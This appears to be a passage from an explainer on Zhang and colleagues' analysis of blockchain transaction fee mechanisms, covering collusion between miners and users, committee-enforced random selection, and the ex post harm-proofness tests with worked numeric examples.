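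- **No MIC:** the *all-or-nothing posted price* confirms all the bids if there are at most two and both are above 6, and otherwise confirms none. The miner receives a fixed amount per winner, so it loses money if it excludes one. But if three users bid above 6, the miner can profit by dropping one of them.
- **No coalition harm-proofness:** the *posted price with random selection* draws up to two winners from the bids of at least 6. The miner receives a fixed total if anyone wins. Instead of drawing at random, the miner can give a place to a partner at an outsider's expense.
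- **No UIC:** the first-price auction without burning has the other three properties.

### What a committee can enforce

The posted price with random selection fails only because the miner controls the draw. If a committee enforces the draw, as in the MPC-assisted model, and fewer than half of the committee's members collude, the mechanism satisfies UIC, MIC and all three kinds of harm-proofness, and it pays the miners. To reduce an outsider's chance of winning, a coalition has to add bids at or above the price. Those bids also reduce its own members' chances, and the coalition must pay for any fake bid that wins.

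The mechanism does not satisfy SCP. No useful mechanism can satisfy both UIC and SCP when two users collude, even with a committee. Coalition harm-proofness still prevents colluders from profiting at anyone else's expense. In an earlier example with one place and a price of 2, the users with values of 10 and 3 raised their expected joint utility from 3 to 4 by having the 3-bidder stay out. This also raised the expected utility of the third user, who values the place at 5, from 1 to 1.5.

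Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a miner also profits. Suppose the price is 6, the miners share a total of 1 if anyone wins, and a third of them collude with a user who values a place at 5.9. If nobody else is willing to pay 6, the user can bid 6 and lose 0.1, while the colluding miners gain 0.33 and the other miners gain too. If someone else were already winning, her bid would not increase the miners' total, so the coalition would gain nothing.

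The theorem covers coalitions with no more users than the block has places. Its proof shows that larger coalitions cannot hurt other users either, but they could hurt honest miners. A coalition that profits from keeping one member out can afford to leave the block empty occasionally, which deprives the other miners of their share.

The diluted posted price limits how much a coalition can gain, but not how much it can harm others. Random selection limits that harm without needing blank tickets, which can leave places empty, but it does not limit the coalition's gain.

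Zhang and colleagues say the committee does not have to hide the bids if a system stops miners from leaving bids out and a random number that nobody can influence is drawn after bidding closes. They think this could build on Ethereum's existing source of randomness and on FOCIL, a proposal in which a committee lists transactions that a block must include.

The mechanism needs this random draw. Zhang and colleagues prove that even with a committee, a mechanism without randomness that satisfies UIC and user harm-proofness confirms nobody when there are more bids than places. The miner can no longer replace one user's bid with another's, so the proof uses a single user lying about her value. Suppose she bids 10 and wins at a price of 5, while another user bids 8 and loses. If her value were 6 and she bid 6, she would still win at 5, and harm-proofness would require the higher bid of 8 to win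 too. But she could then bid 10 instead, still pay 5, and make the other user lose. To prevent this, every bid above a winner's price must also win, which again leads to too many winners.

The all-or-nothing posted price comes as close to having all the desired properties as this theorem allows. With a committee, it has them all, because the miners can no longer drop bids to make the rest fit.

### Why the test is ex post

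Zhang and colleagues choose ex post definitions because pending bids are often public. This matters even more for harm than for profit, because harming others without any loss to oneself often requires having seen the other bids.

Suppose one place is for sale in a second-price auction, and a user with a value of 5 knows only that her rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. If she bids 5.1, she has a 1% chance of winning at a price above her value. The overbid costs her 0.0005 on average, so a Bayesian version of the test would allow it. But it costs her rival about 0.05 on average, mainly because he pays 0.1 more when he wins. The griefing factor is about 99, and a smaller overbid would make it larger.

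The ex post test has the same gap. It rules out harmful deviations that are free or profitable for the attacker, but permits one that costs the attacker a cent, however much it costs others.

### Harm compared with what?

The test measures harm relative to honest play rather than equilibrium play. Zhang and colleagues chose this because an auction may have several equilibria or none, while honest play is always well defined. The drawback is that a first-price auction passes every harm test because honest users bid their full values and so have no surplus to lose, even though real users would bid less.

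Suppose two users value a single place at 10 and 8 and bid 5 and 4. The first user would gain 5, but the miner and the second user can exclude her and raise their joint utility from 5 to 8. The test does not count her loss because she would have gained nothing by bidding 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore want harm-proofness together with UIC and MIC, which make honest play an equilibrium.

Even then, honest play can be a poor standard. Under the all-or-nothing posted price, someone with no transaction to send can keep everyone from getting a place by bidding zero. This costs the attacker nothing and can deprive every other user of a gain. But zero is the honest bid for someone who values a place at zero, so the mechanism still passes the test.
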